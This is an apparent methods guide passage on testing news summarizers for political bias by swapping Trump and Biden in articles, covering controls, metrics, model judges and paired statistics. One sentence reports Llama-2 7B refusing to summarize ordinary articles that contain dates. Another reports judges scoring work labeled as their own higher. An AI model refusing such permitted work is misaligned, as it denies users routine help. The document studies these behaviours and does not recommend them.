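Suppose the report had also said that Biden, who had represented Delaware in the Senate for 36 years, was promoting the infrastructure law he had signed that month. The tester could cut the Senate career from both versions, as with the lunch. But cutting the law would remove the reason for the president's visit to the bridge, and keeping it would credit Trump with Biden's law. The tester therefore discards the article and records the reason before looking at any summaries.

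## Running the summarizer, with controls

Once the pairs are finished, the tester gives both versions of each article to the same summarizer under identical settings. If the Biden version went to one model and the Trump version to its successor, the tester couldn't tell whether a difference between the summaries came from the change of name or the change of model. The choice of settings can also affect the result.

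Zhou and Tan ran all four summarizers at their default settings, which they considered the most likely choice in real applications. They acknowledge that other settings can produce summaries with different properties, and their results don't show whether the differences between the Trump and Biden summaries would shrink, grow or reverse in shorter summaries or with another method of choosing words. They also compared only one summary of each version, so the results don't show how much two summaries of the same article vary.

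### Settings that can change the result

**Prompt wording.** A chat model needs an instruction, and small changes to its wording can greatly affect the output. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) audited language models that rate the urgency of emergency patients from 1 to 5. Each patient description had a male and a female version. With a plain instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently in 12.0% of pairs. With an instruction to reason step by step, it did so in 57.5%. Telling GPT-4.1-Nano to ignore demographics raised its rate from 9.9% to 38.1%. These increases are a good reason to try several prompts, although rating patients is a different task from summarizing.

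Steen and Markert drew one of ten prompts at random for each Llama-2 summary, so their results don't depend on a single wording. In a swap test, both versions of an article should get the same prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, also recommends controlling the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. All ten of Steen and Markert's prompts called the text "old", because Llama-2 7B sometimes refused to summarize articles containing dates. Testers should count refusals, since a model might refuse one politician's articles more often, and dropping those pairs would hide the difference.

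**Requested length.** At default settings, average summaries in Steen and Markert's study ranged from 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) for BART trained on XSum to 164 for Llama-2 7B. The BART summaries named 0.27 people on average, and the Llama-2 70B summaries named 1.79. If most summaries name nobody, the count of names can't differ much between the two versions. The tester should request the same length for both versions and record the actual length, because Zhou and Tan found that lengths differed slightly even within pairs.

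**Temperature.** A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a temperature of zero should, in theory, always select the most probable token. The hardware can still cause variation at zero, however. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these hardware effects barely move probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly change those between 0.2 and 0.8. Longer outputs are affected more because they contain more tokens that could change. Some models don't offer the setting: *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature.

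Young and Matthews sent the same descriptions to Gemini-3-Flash twice at temperature zero, and 2 of 499 ratings changed. A hundred-word summary can vary in many more ways than a one-digit rating. A low temperature makes the test more precise, but the provider's default is closer to what readers get.

Companies update hosted models, sometimes without changing the name. The tester should record the exact model version and the service that ran it, and process both versions of each article close together in time.

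### Rerun variation

To measure rerun variation, the tester summarizes the unchanged article several times, scores how much each pair of summaries differs, and averages the scores. Repeating this with the altered article is worthwhile because summaries may vary more with one name than with the other.

In an invented example, dissimilarity is scored from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Two summaries of the same article about Biden differ by 0.18. The tester then swaps in Trump's name, summarizes the altered article, and puts Biden's name back into the summary. The result differs from a summary of the original article by 0.22. Since rerunning the summarizer without a swap already produces a difference of 0.18, only 0.04 can be attributed to the name. A real test would average both figures over many articles, because chance strongly affects the figures for any single article.

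Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FairPair*, made this comparison for gender. Six language models continued short descriptions of a man called John and a woman called Jane, each with a job. The researchers sampled many continuations and changed John to Jane in his, so that both sets were about Jane. This step matters because scoring tools can themselves react to identity words, as Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier did. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues then compute

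F = B² / (V_John × V_Jane)

where B is the average dissimilarity between the two sets, and each V is the average dissimilarity among reruns of one prompt. F is close to 1 if the swap adds nothing to rerun variation. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, the V values were 0.787 and 0.813, B was 0.814, and F was 1.04. Nearly all of the raw dissimilarity was rerun variation, although the small excess was statistically significant. In the invented example, F would be 0.22² / 0.18², or about 1.5, if reruns of the Trump version also differ by 0.18.

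*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) generalizes the idea to any change in the input. The method samples many outputs before and after the change, then estimates how much the whole distribution of outputs differs and whether chance could explain the difference.

### Why dissimilarity needs a baseline and Δ does not

Suppose a summarizer names the politician either once or twice, with equal probability, whoever the politician is. The paired difference is −1 in a quarter of pairs, 0 in half and +1 in the remaining quarter. The average difference is 0, which is correct because the name has no effect, but the average absolute difference is 0.5.

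Adding more articles doesn't fix this. With 10,000 pairs, the signed average would usually fall within 0.014 of zero, while the unsigned average would stay near 0.5. A dissimilarity score can't be negative, so it behaves like the unsigned average, and random variation always pushes it up. In Δ, positive and negative random differences cancel, so random variation makes Δ less precise but doesn't push it in either direction.

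This also affects how many summaries to make. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two kinds of noise, one from rerunning a model on the same question and the other from the choice of questions. In a swap test, more summaries per article reduce only the first kind, while more articles reduce both. If the total number of summaries is fixed, the tester usually gets the most precise Δ by using as many articles as possible and summarizing each version once. Repeated runs on a sample of the articles can then measure rerun variation.

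Repeats are more useful when texts are scarce. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) studied racial and gender bias in summaries of only 154 life-story interviews. Each model summarized every interview with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers averaged the wording and emotion scores over the five runs.

### Comparing the swap with a harmless edit

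Swapping an entity can change a summary more than rerunning the summarizer does, just because the text is different. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the result of the gender swap alone would have been weak evidence of gender bias.

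They also tested two Llama models on 100 patient descriptions, with four kinds of edit and three questions about treatment. Of the 24 combinations of model, edit and question, 14 showed more change than reruns did. Only 2 of those 14 showed more change than paraphrases did. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain all of the drop from 14 to 2. Still, a rerun control alone would probably have overstated the effects.

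The harmless edit should be about as large as the swap, because larger edits can change more of a model's output. On one question, the smaller Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%. For a political article, the tester could paraphrase about as many words as the swap changes, or rename a bystander, such as changing Mayor Ann Keller to Mayor Ruth Palmer in the Dayton report.

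This control matters even for a summarizer that gives the same output every time. Zhou and Tan found that ProphetNet's summaries changed most after a swap, and they suggest that it may encode the most differences between Trump and Biden. But its summaries may also change most after any edit, and Zhou and Tan did not run the harmless edits that would distinguish the two explanations.

### Control names and the other controls

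| Control | What the tester does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Summarizes the unchanged article again | Random variation |
| Harmless edit | Rewords a few words or renames a bystander | Sensitivity to any edit |
| Same-party name | Replaces Trump with Bush, or Biden with Obama | Party as the whole cause |
| Fictional or unknown name | Inserts a name with no public record | A reaction to any replacement of the name |
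| Both directions | Edits Trump articles to name Biden, and the reverse | Damage from editing |
| Biased summarizer | Adds a bias on purpose | A test too weak to find bias |

Zhou and Tan added Obama and Bush to check that their findings were robust, which also gave them same-party swaps for Biden and Trump. Control names like these help narrow down the cause of an effect. Suppose replacing Trump with Biden raises the number of mentions by 0.3 per summary. If replacing Trump with Bush also raises it by 0.3, party can't be the whole cause, because Trump and Bush are both Republicans. If a fictional name has the same effect, the cause is probably either Trump's name or the editing itself. The Biden articles can help separate these two causes, since damage from editing should also appear when Obama replaces Biden.

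If Biden and Obama each raise the number of mentions by 0.3 while Bush leaves it unchanged, the cause might instead be party. But two names per party are still very few, and Biden and Obama also served in the same administration, which could explain the similarity.

A fictional name shows roughly how the summarizer treats a person when its only information about them comes from the article. But a name like "President Martin Hale" contradicts what the model learned in training, and his obscurity could also affect the summary. Several invented names are better than one, because a single name may have unintended associations.

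### A summarizer made biased on purpose

If a test finds no difference, either the summarizer has little bias or the test can't detect the bias it has. Steen and Markert had to consider both possibilities after their seven summarizers showed almost no tendency to favor men or women when selecting content. They added the sentence "Please put a particular focus on the women mentioned in the text" to the prompt for Llama-2 13B and checked that the model followed the instruction instead of refusing.

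| Score | Normal prompt | Prompt favoring women |
|---|---|---|
| Word list (shift in the shares of male and female words) | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Entity inclusion (gap in the odds of being mentioned) | 0.04 | 0.71 |

Both scores rose far beyond their margins of error, so the measures can detect a strong preference. This makes the low scores under the normal prompt more convincing, but the control doesn't show that the measures would detect a subtle preference.

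Yang and colleagues checked their method with a strong change and a trivial one. When they asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. Making the patient a year older had barely more effect than a paraphrase.

For politicians, the tester could add "Mention Donald Trump as little as possible" to the prompt for both versions. Only the Trump version mentions him, so the instruction should clearly shift Δ for mentions. To imitate a weaker bias, the tester could add the instruction for only one article pair in ten, which would cut the expected effect to about a tenth. Repeating this with smaller shares of the pairs shows roughly how small a bias the test can detect.

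### Separating the name from the group

A swap from Trump to Biden changes the person and the party together. Young and Matthews's main swap similarly changed a patient's gender and first name at once, so for two of their five models they ran the changes separately on the same 9,346 descriptions. The gender-only swap turned "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The name-only swap kept gender and race the same, for example by replacing Keisha with Aaliyah, another name from their pool for Black women.

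The table shows how often the rating changed and in which direction. In the first two rows, a ratio above 1 means the female version received the less urgent rating more often than the male version. In the name-only row, both versions have the same gender, so the ratio shows only whether the rating changed more often in one direction than the other.

| What changed | DeepSeek-V3.1: ratings changed | DeepSeek-V3.1: ratio | Gemini-3-Flash: ratings changed | Gemini-3-Flash: ratio |
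|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

Changing the name altered almost as many of DeepSeek's ratings as changing the gender, but the changes from the new name balanced out. A tester who only counted changes would have missed this. Young and Matthews used their rerun control only on Gemini, so it's unclear how many of DeepSeek's changes were random.

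Oddly, changing one thing altered more of Gemini's ratings than changing both. This may be because Young and Matthews ran the main Gemini test through one online service and the separate swaps through another. The number of outputs they report for the separate swaps is too small to include new ratings of the original descriptions, so those comparisons probably mix a change of service with a change of wording. They ran DeepSeek on one service throughout, and its ratings show no such jump.

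The same design works for politicians with some changes. The name-only swap replaces a politician with another of the same party, gender and office, such as one male Republican senator with another. The group-only swap keeps the name and changes the party label, so it needs a fictional politician, because calling Trump a Democrat would contradict well-known facts. For example, "Senator Paul Merrick, a Republican" can become "Senator Paul Merrick, a Democrat", as long as the rest of the article suits both parties.

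Replacing Keisha with Aaliyah swaps one ordinary first name for another, but replacing Trump with another Republican usually changes the person's prominence too, because few Republicans have received anything like his news coverage. Swapping two senators of similar rank comes closer to the original design.

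## Measuring the summaries

Each feature captures one kind of difference between summaries and misses others, and two features can point in opposite directions for the same pair.

Before scoring the summaries, the tester should remove the difference in names that the swap created. The tester can restore the original name in the altered article's summary, as Zhou and Tan did, or mask the name in both summaries with a neutral marker such as PERSON. Before doing either, the tester should record which names appear. A summary of an article altered to name Trump may still mention Biden, because the summarizer learned in training who really did what the article describes. Restoring the original name would then change "Trump" to "Biden" and hide the fact that the summary had named both men.

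### How alike the two summaries are

Zhou and Tan began with a similarity score:

similarity = 2M / T

The similarity score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both summaries. Two 50-word summaries with 40 matching words score 2 × 40 / 100 = 0.8, and identical summaries score 1. If two 50-word summaries differ only in a surname that each uses twice, they score 0.96 before the names are swapped back and 1 afterward.

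The score depends on word order as well as word choice. Zhou and Tan used SequenceMatcher, a Python tool that finds the longest run of matching words, then searches again to the left and right of it. If two 25-word sentences trade places, only one of them can match, and the score falls to 0.5 even though the words are the same.

SequenceMatcher also has a default setting that can distort results. When the second text has at least 200 items, it treats frequent items as junk, according to Python documentation in the source code of Google's Chromium browser. It checks only the second text for junk, so reversing the order of the texts can change the score. A 50-word summary is well below the limit if the tester compares words but above it if the tester compares letters, in which case nearly every common letter counts as junk. It is safest to compare words and switch the setting off.

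A similarity score doesn't show which politician a difference favors. It could be 0.8 whether the Trump summary dropped a scandal or an achievement, and it means little without the rerun and harmless-edit baselines. Similarity is more useful for finding articles worth reading. Zhou and Tan compared the vocabulary of the quarter of articles with the most similar summaries and the quarter with the least similar ones to see which subjects were sensitive to the swap.

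### Counting the politician

The simplest feature with a direction is the number of times a summary names the politician. It comes in three versions:

- the raw count
- the share of summaries that name the politician at least once
- the count per 100 words, which is 100 × mentions / words

Zhou and Tan divided all their counts by summary length, because the abstractive summarizers tended to write slightly longer summaries for Trump. Dividing by length makes long and short summaries comparable, but it can also create a difference when the counts are equal. If a summarizer names each politician twice, but uses 50 words for one summary and 56 for the other, the rates are 4.0 and 3.6 mentions per 100 words.

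The raw count and the rate are both valid measures. A longer summary can mention a name as many times as a shorter one but at a lower rate, so the tester should report the count, the rate and the length together. If the rate and length differ but the count doesn't, the finding is about length.

A larger problem is that a summary can refer to a politician without naming him. One article in Zhou and Tan's collection is about Tony Schwartz, who helped write Trump's book *The Art of the Deal*. They print BART's two summaries of the article as an example of Trump's name appearing less often than Biden's. Counting every reference to the politician gives a different result.

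| Form of reference | Summary of the original (Trump) | Summary of the altered article (Biden) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, including once in the book title | 1 | 4 |
| "The president" | 1 | 0 |
| "He" | 2 | 0 |
| All references | 4 | 4 |

BART's summaries mention the two men equally often and differ only in the words used for them. In another printed pair, the measures conflict. ProphetNet's summary of an article about vote counting names Trump once, then calls him "he" and "the president". The summary of the altered article uses Biden's name three times, but two of those describe his campaign and his supporters. Counting names puts Biden ahead three to one, while counting references to the man himself puts Trump ahead by the same margin.

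These pairs are only illustrations, and in the cyber-defense pair the Trump summary doesn't refer to him at all. But replacing Trump's name with his title may partly explain Zhou and Tan's finding that abstractive summaries name him less often, since all three abstractive models also used the word "president" more in the Trump versions.

Counting "the president" is easy when the article involves only one president. To count "he", the tester has to work out whom each pronoun refers to. A coreference tool can do this for most summaries, and a person can check a sample. The tester should count phrases like "the Biden campaign" separately, because they name the politician without describing anything the politician did.

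### Inclusion bias as an odds ratio

Inclusion bias concerns whether a summary mentions a person at all. Steen and Markert measure it with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If p_A is the probability that a summary mentions a person from group A who appears in the article, and p_B is the same for group B, then

inclusion bias = [p_A / (1 − p_A)] / [p_B / (1 − p_B)] − 1

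with the larger odds on top. Suppose summaries mention Biden with probability 0.80 and Trump with probability 0.75. The odds are 4 and 3, so the score is 4/3 − 1 = 0.33. An unbiased summarizer scores 0.

Steen and Markert chose odds so that they could compare summarizers that mention many people with summarizers that mention few, but the resulting score is hard to picture. Probabilities of 0.10 and 0.077 also give 0.33, although they differ by about two percentage points instead of five. Llama-2 13B scored 0.71 when told to focus on women, which would mean that women had a 63% chance of being mentioned if men had a 50% chance. Reporting both probabilities beside the score avoids this confusion.

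Putting the larger odds on top also hides which politician the summarizer favors and prevents the score from falling below zero, so random variation pushes it upward, as it does with dissimilarity. If the tester instead always puts Biden's odds on top and takes the logarithm, the example gives +0.29 when the summarizer favors Biden and −0.29 when it favors Trump.

The tester also needs a rule for matching names in the summary to people in the article. Steen and Markert match a name to a person if it contains that person's last name and any other word in it is the person's first name or a title. Under this rule, "President Biden" counts as Joe Biden, but "Jill Biden" does not.

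Their articles included both men and women, who competed for space in the same summary. In an entity-swap test, each version of the article includes only one of the two politicians, so he competes for space only with the rest of the story. The odds ratio therefore shows whether the name affects his chance of being mentioned, but not whether the summarizer would be more likely to mention one politician than the other if both were in the article.

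### Guessing the politician from a masked summary

Distinguishability is a broader measure that doesn't require the tester to know what to look for. Steen and Markert replace every name with a marker and every pronoun with a form of "they". For each summary, they compute its average similarity to other summaries of the same article with people of the same gender, and to those with people of the other gender. They guess the gender with the higher average. The score is

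distinguishability = 2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1

Guessing correctly for 60 out of 100 summaries gives a score of 0.20, and guessing no better than chance gives 0. The test used two kinds of similarity, one based on the words in the summaries and one based on Sentence-BERT, a model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers.

Applying this to politicians takes some care, because each guess needs several summaries of each version. Steen and Markert got these by making 20 versions of every article with different first names. A tester can't vary Donald Trump's name that way, so they would have to rerun the summarizer. If it gives the same output every time, all the Trump summaries of an article are identical, and even a one-word difference from the Biden summaries makes every guess correct. The tester could vary the summaries by making small, harmless edits to both versions,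 such as renaming a bystander.

The title "former vice president" identifies Biden as clearly as his name does, so a strict test would mask it. But masking titles would hide a difference in treatment when a summarizer calls Trump "the president" and Biden by name. Running the test with titles masked and unmasked shows how much of the score depends on them.

A high score shows that the summaries differ depending on the politician, but not how they differ, so someone has to read the most distinguishable ones. When Steen and Markert did this, they found that the BART model trained on XSum sometimes described a woman as the first to hold a post when the article made no such claim.

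### Invented people and facts

Hallucinations can differ between the two versions in number and in kind. Steen and Markert count a person as invented if the name in the summary matches nobody in the article and contains at least one word the article doesn't use. Their hallucination bias score is how far the groups' shares of these names are from an even split. If 90% of invented people are men, the score is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

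For politicians, it is more useful to count the unsupported names in each summary and compare the counts within pairs. Zhou and Tan found that abstractive models often made up references to journalists. PEGASUS, summarizing a *Columbus Dispatch* article about immigration, attributed opinions to Ruben Navarrette, who neither wrote the article nor is named in it. If such references make news reports look like opinion pieces more often for one politician than for the other, readers of the summaries would get a different impression of him.

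Steen and Markert noticed that models sometimes reinstated the person from the original news event despite the edit. These errors should be counted separately from other invented names. In an entity-swap test they can happen only in the altered version, so they raise the hallucination count on one side of every pair. They are evidence of a knowledge conflict and would appear whichever politician the summarizer favored.

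Matching names misses false statements about people who do appear in the article. For example, the false statement in a PEGASUS summary that Biden read Amanda Gorman's inaugural poem passes the check because Biden is in the article. To catch such errors, a reader or a fact-checking model has to compare each statement with the version of the article that the summarizer received. Otherwise, false statements created by the swap will be counted as hallucinations.

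Huang and colleagues measure entity coverage, the share of the source's named people, places and organizations that the summary keeps. If an article names 20 and the summary keeps 5, coverage is 0.25. In an entity-swap test, a lower value for one politician would mean that the summarizer tends to keep his name in place of others, or that it writes vaguer summaries when the article names him.

### Particular words

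A tester who suspects in advance that certain words will differ in frequency can count them, again per 100 words. Zhou and Tan counted "Vice President", because Biden's title changed during the period they studied, and "administration", because writing "the Biden administration" instead of "Biden" presents a presidency as a collective effort rather than one man's.

However, counting the word "administration" also counts mentions of the Food and Drug Administration, which are common in articles about vaccines. And a summary that replaces "the Trump administration" with "the White House" scores zero, even though it still describes a collective effort. Counting both phrases together would distinguish a change of wording from a change of emphasis.

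Counting a list of related words is less fragile than counting a single word. For his study of care notes, Rickman made four lists, covering physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language. He had two language models search the original notes for phrases on each theme, then removed irrelevant entries by hand. Both versions of each note used the listed words equally often, so any difference in the summaries came from the summarizers. For political news, the themes might be legislation, scandal and family life.

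To find differences nobody predicted, the tester can compare every word. A common method is "Fightin' Words", which the political scientist Burt Monroe and two colleagues published in 2009. Suppose a word appears a times among the n_A words of all the Biden summaries, and b times among the n_B words of all the Trump summaries. The method computes

δ = ln[a / (n_A − a)] − ln[b / (n_B − b)]

z = δ / √(1/a + 1/b)

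after adding a small constant to each count, so that a word with a count of zero doesn't break the formula. The first line is the logarithm of an odds ratio, and the second divides it by its approximate standard deviation.

If "infrastructure" appears 60 times in 50,000 words about Biden and 30 times in 50,000 words about Trump, δ is about 0.69 and z is 3.1. If it appears 6 and 3 times instead, δ is the same but z is only 1.0. The method therefore ranks words by the strength of the evidence, whereas a plain ratio would put the rarest words at the top.

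A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction would be unusual for a single word, but a comparison of 10,000 words would produce about 500 such scores by chance even if the name had no effect. The formula also treats each use of a word as separate evidence, although one summary may use the same word four times. Rickman guarded against both problems by correcting for the number of words tested and requiring each difference to hold up in a second analysis that compared versions of the same note. A simpler safeguard is to find the words that differ in half of the articles and test them in the other half.

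### When the scorer reacts to the name

Word counts don't measure how favorable a summary is, so testers often use a sentiment scorer, a program that rates how positive a text is. They then take the difference between the two summaries' ratings. The scorer is usually a trained model, so it may have learned to rate a text differently depending on which politician it names.

In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) found political bias in a Polish sentiment model that their own laboratory had built. Given only the names of 24 politicians, the model returned scores from 42.3 to 56.6 on a 0-to-100 scale. Party and gender together explained about two-thirds of the variation. When the researchers removed every text mentioning those politicians from the training data and retrained the model, the explained share fell to 42%.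 The model had apparently learned some of its reaction to the names from how people had rated those texts.

In an entity-swap test, a scorer that rates text differently depending on the politician named can make an unbiased summarizer look biased. If it rates any text five points lower for naming Trump instead of Biden, two otherwise identical summaries will score five points apart. Adding more articles would make the estimate of this false difference more precise but would not reduce the difference.

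The first remedy is to score the paired source articles. They differ only in the name, so a consistent difference between their scores comes from the scorer. Rickman tested three scorers this way and rejected one. However, a name makes up a larger share of a 50-word summary than of an 800-word article, so a scorer that passes this test could still fail on summaries. A closer check is to change only the name in finished summaries and score them again.

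The second remedy is masking, which replaces each name with a neutral marker before scoring. This is slightly better than restoring the names, even though restoring them makes both summaries name the same man. If the scorer deducts a point for every "Trump", a summary that names him four times still loses more points than one that names him once. Masking avoids this, provided the scorer doesn't react to the marker too.

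Plisiecki and colleagues recommend a third option, scorers that look words up in a fixed list of positive and negative terms. These scorers can't learn a bias for or against politicians, but "trump" is also an English verb, and a list that rates it as positive would raise the scores of summaries that name Trump. Masking names before scoring also solves this problem.

Even an impartial scorer may measure a sentence's overall tone instead of its sentiment toward the person it names. "Biden condemned the horrific attack" is full of negative words but doesn't criticize Biden. Huang and colleagues therefore use a classifier that rates sentiment toward a chosen person. They compare the ratings for the source with those for the summary using Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one set of ratings into the other.

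Suppose 20% of an article's sentences about a politician are negative, 60% neutral and 20% positive, and the summary has 40%, 60% and 0%. With the three labels placed at −1, 0 and +1, the distance is 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if the summary had become more positive by the same amount. The change in the average rating, here −0.4, is more informative for an entity-swap test because it shows the direction of the shift. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human checks would help show how the classifier's errors affect their scores.

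### Model judges

Many testers now use a chat model to score the summaries. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used the language model Qwen-3-32B to rate summaries from 1 to 5 for political neutrality and left a survey of human experts for future work. A chat model can pick up context and irony that a word list misses, but what it has learned about the people in the text can also affect its scores.

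*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested four models on 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with and without a party's name attached. The models labeled each statement's view of immigration as positive, negative or neutral. Adding the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. The models, from OpenAI and Meta, are now old. Using the party name also isn't always an error, since a vague promise of a "modern" immigration policy may mean different things from different parties. But if a judge uses the name, its labels don't show the tester what the summary's own words convey.

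Names and labels still affect the scores newer judges give. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), three current models graded identical documents under different filenames, and a human name in the filename earned a higher grade than no label. Names that suggested an Asian author had no clear effect on average, but they had large effects on individual documents. The experiment used only four documents, so its exact numbers may not carry over to others. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues found that ten models gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as someone else's, whoever had produced it. An entity-swap test should therefore hide from the judge which model wrote the summaries and which summary came from the altered article.

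An entity-swap test can cancel out a judge's general political lean, because the tester subtracts one summary's score from the other's. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges on a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning. The judges gave a clearly left-leaning response an average of 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5. They agreed closely with one another, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are neutral. But if a judge adds 15 points to every summary, the difference between the two scores stays the same, and only a reaction that depends on the name would change it.

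Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, ran one of the most thorough checks on a judge. They swapped the countries in descriptions of international conflicts and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how unequally a model had treated the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 15. The judge saw each pair of answers twice, in both orders, because the order can affect the score. The researchers then checked the judge in three ways:

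- **Masking.** With the countries' names hidden, Claude's scores agreed with its earlier ones almost as well as when it repeated the task with the names visible (0.97 against 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement).
- **A second judge.** GLM-4.7, a model from another developer, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on the contested country pairs, but ranked the tested models in nearly the same order.
- **Human raters.** On randomly chosen pairs, Claude's agreement with two people was 0.69, while the two people's agreement with each other was 0.81. On the full set, which included pairs chosen because they caused disagreement, the figures were 0.50 and 0.75.

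These results support using the judge for averages over many pairs, but not for a verdict on any single pair. They concern countries, so a tester would have to repeat the masking check with politicians.

Agreement with people can be much weaker. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three model judges' average score for left or right lean correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings of 100 responses. The researchers had chosen responses on which the judges disagreed most. Errors unrelated to the name would only make Δ less precise, as rerun variation does. A human check should therefore test whether the errors differ between the Trump and Biden summaries, as well as how large they are.

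Clumsy edits can mislead judges too. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation raised the bias measured in model judges, especially unstable ones. If a swap leaves "a Obama adviser" in the altered article, the error may carry over into its summary, and only one summary in the pair will contain it.

### Repeating a decision on masked summaries

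A difference in wording may or may not matter to people who rely on the summary. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) tested whether such a difference would change a decision. They started from 70 short requests, such as an application for a mortgage or for parole, each with arguments for and against. They varied the applicant's age, gender and cultural background, in English and Dutch, and used two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

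In the first part, the models read the full request and answered yes or no. The applicant's identity affected both models' answers. The largest gap came from GPT-4o in Dutch. Excluding requests where the answer was nearly certain, its probability of "yes" was 19 percentage points higher for African-American applicants than for European-American ones.

In the second part, the models summarized the requests. A program masked the words that revealed age, gender or background, and the researchers repeated the yes-or-no question on the masked summaries. They also compared the summaries on sentiment, length and word overlap with the source. Masking was essential because the first part had shown that these models react to identity when they make the decision, and the second part would otherwise have measured that reaction again, even if the summaries were identical apart from the identity words.

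The masked summaries led to almost the same decisions for every group. Only one of 64 comparisons with the reference group (European-American men aged 65) was statistically significant. In that comparison, 25-year-olds had a higher chance of a "yes" with GPT-3.5's English summaries. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, and Huijzer and Chen also suspect that this one is a false positive. The other measures showed negligible differences.

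The test may have missed small effects, though. In the first part, at most 29 of the 70 requests had an average probability of "yes" between 5% and 95%. If the summaries kept the arguments that made the other answers so certain, a slight shift in emphasis was unlikely to change the decision. A political version should use questions that the judge answers with less certainty, such as whether the masked official handled the matter well, and should first confirm that a deliberately slanted summary changes the answer.

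### Choosing the main feature

The table lists the conclusion that a consistent difference in each feature would support, assuming the controls have ruled out random variation and damage from editing.

| Feature | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The name changes the summary | Whom the change favors |
| Name mentions | Summaries name one politician more often | Whether titles and pronouns make up for it |
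| All references | One politician is more present in the summaries | Whether being present helps or hurts him |
| Inclusion odds ratio | One politician is more likely to be mentioned at all | How prominent he is once mentioned |
| Distinguishability | Masked summaries still carry traces of the politician | What the traces are |
| Unsupported names and claims | The summarizer invents more for one politician | Whether the inventions flatter him |
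| Chosen words | A word or theme is more common for one politician | Whether other words express the same idea |
| Log-odds z-scores | Certain words deserve a closer look | Whether the difference holds in new articles |
| Sentiment or judge's score, names masked | The wording is more favorable to one politician | Whether human readers agree |
| Decision on masked summaries | The summaries lead a model to different decisions | Whether people would decide differently |

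The tester should choose one main feature before looking at any results, and write down its formula, how it treats names and whether it adjusts for length. Otherwise the choice of feature can determine the result. For the Schwartz article, a tester who counted names would report that BART's summaries play down Trump, while one who counted all references would report no difference.

The main feature to measure should depend on the question. To measure how visible each politician is, a good choice is the number of references of any kind per summary. To measure how favorably the summaries describe them, a judge's score on masked text is better, after a human check. The tester can try out the scoring on a few hundred articles, settle the rules, and then leave those articles out of the test.

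## Testing the paired differences

The tester estimates Δ as the mean of the paired differences for the main feature. A significance test shows whether chance alone could easily produce a mean that far from zero, and an interval around the mean gives a range of plausible values for Δ.

### The paired t-test

Suppose the feature is the number of times a summary names the politician, and a very small test covers eight invented articles.

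| Article | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in B's summary | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mentions in A's summary | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Paired difference | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Write d̄ for the mean of the N paired differences and s for their standard deviation. The test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √N)

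The denominator is the standard error, which measures how much the mean would vary if the tester repeated the test on new articles. Here s is 0.93, the standard error is 0.93 / √8 = 0.33, and t is 0.5 / 0.33 = 1.53. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true mean were zero. For eight pairs it is about 0.17, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 1.27 mentions, so the results are compatible with a slight preference for A, no effect, or an average of one extra mention of B per summary.

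The mention counts vary a lot from article to article, from 0 to 6, but the differences vary much less. The reason is in the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(B − A) = Var(B) + Var(A) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when articles that produce many mentions of A also produce many mentions of B, which happens when the article largely determines the count. In the example, the variance of the differences is 2.86 + 3.43 − 2 × 2.71 = 0.86. A tester who compared the two rows as separate samples would leave out the covariance term, get a standard error of 0.89 and a p-value of about 0.58, and need seven times as many articles for the same precision.

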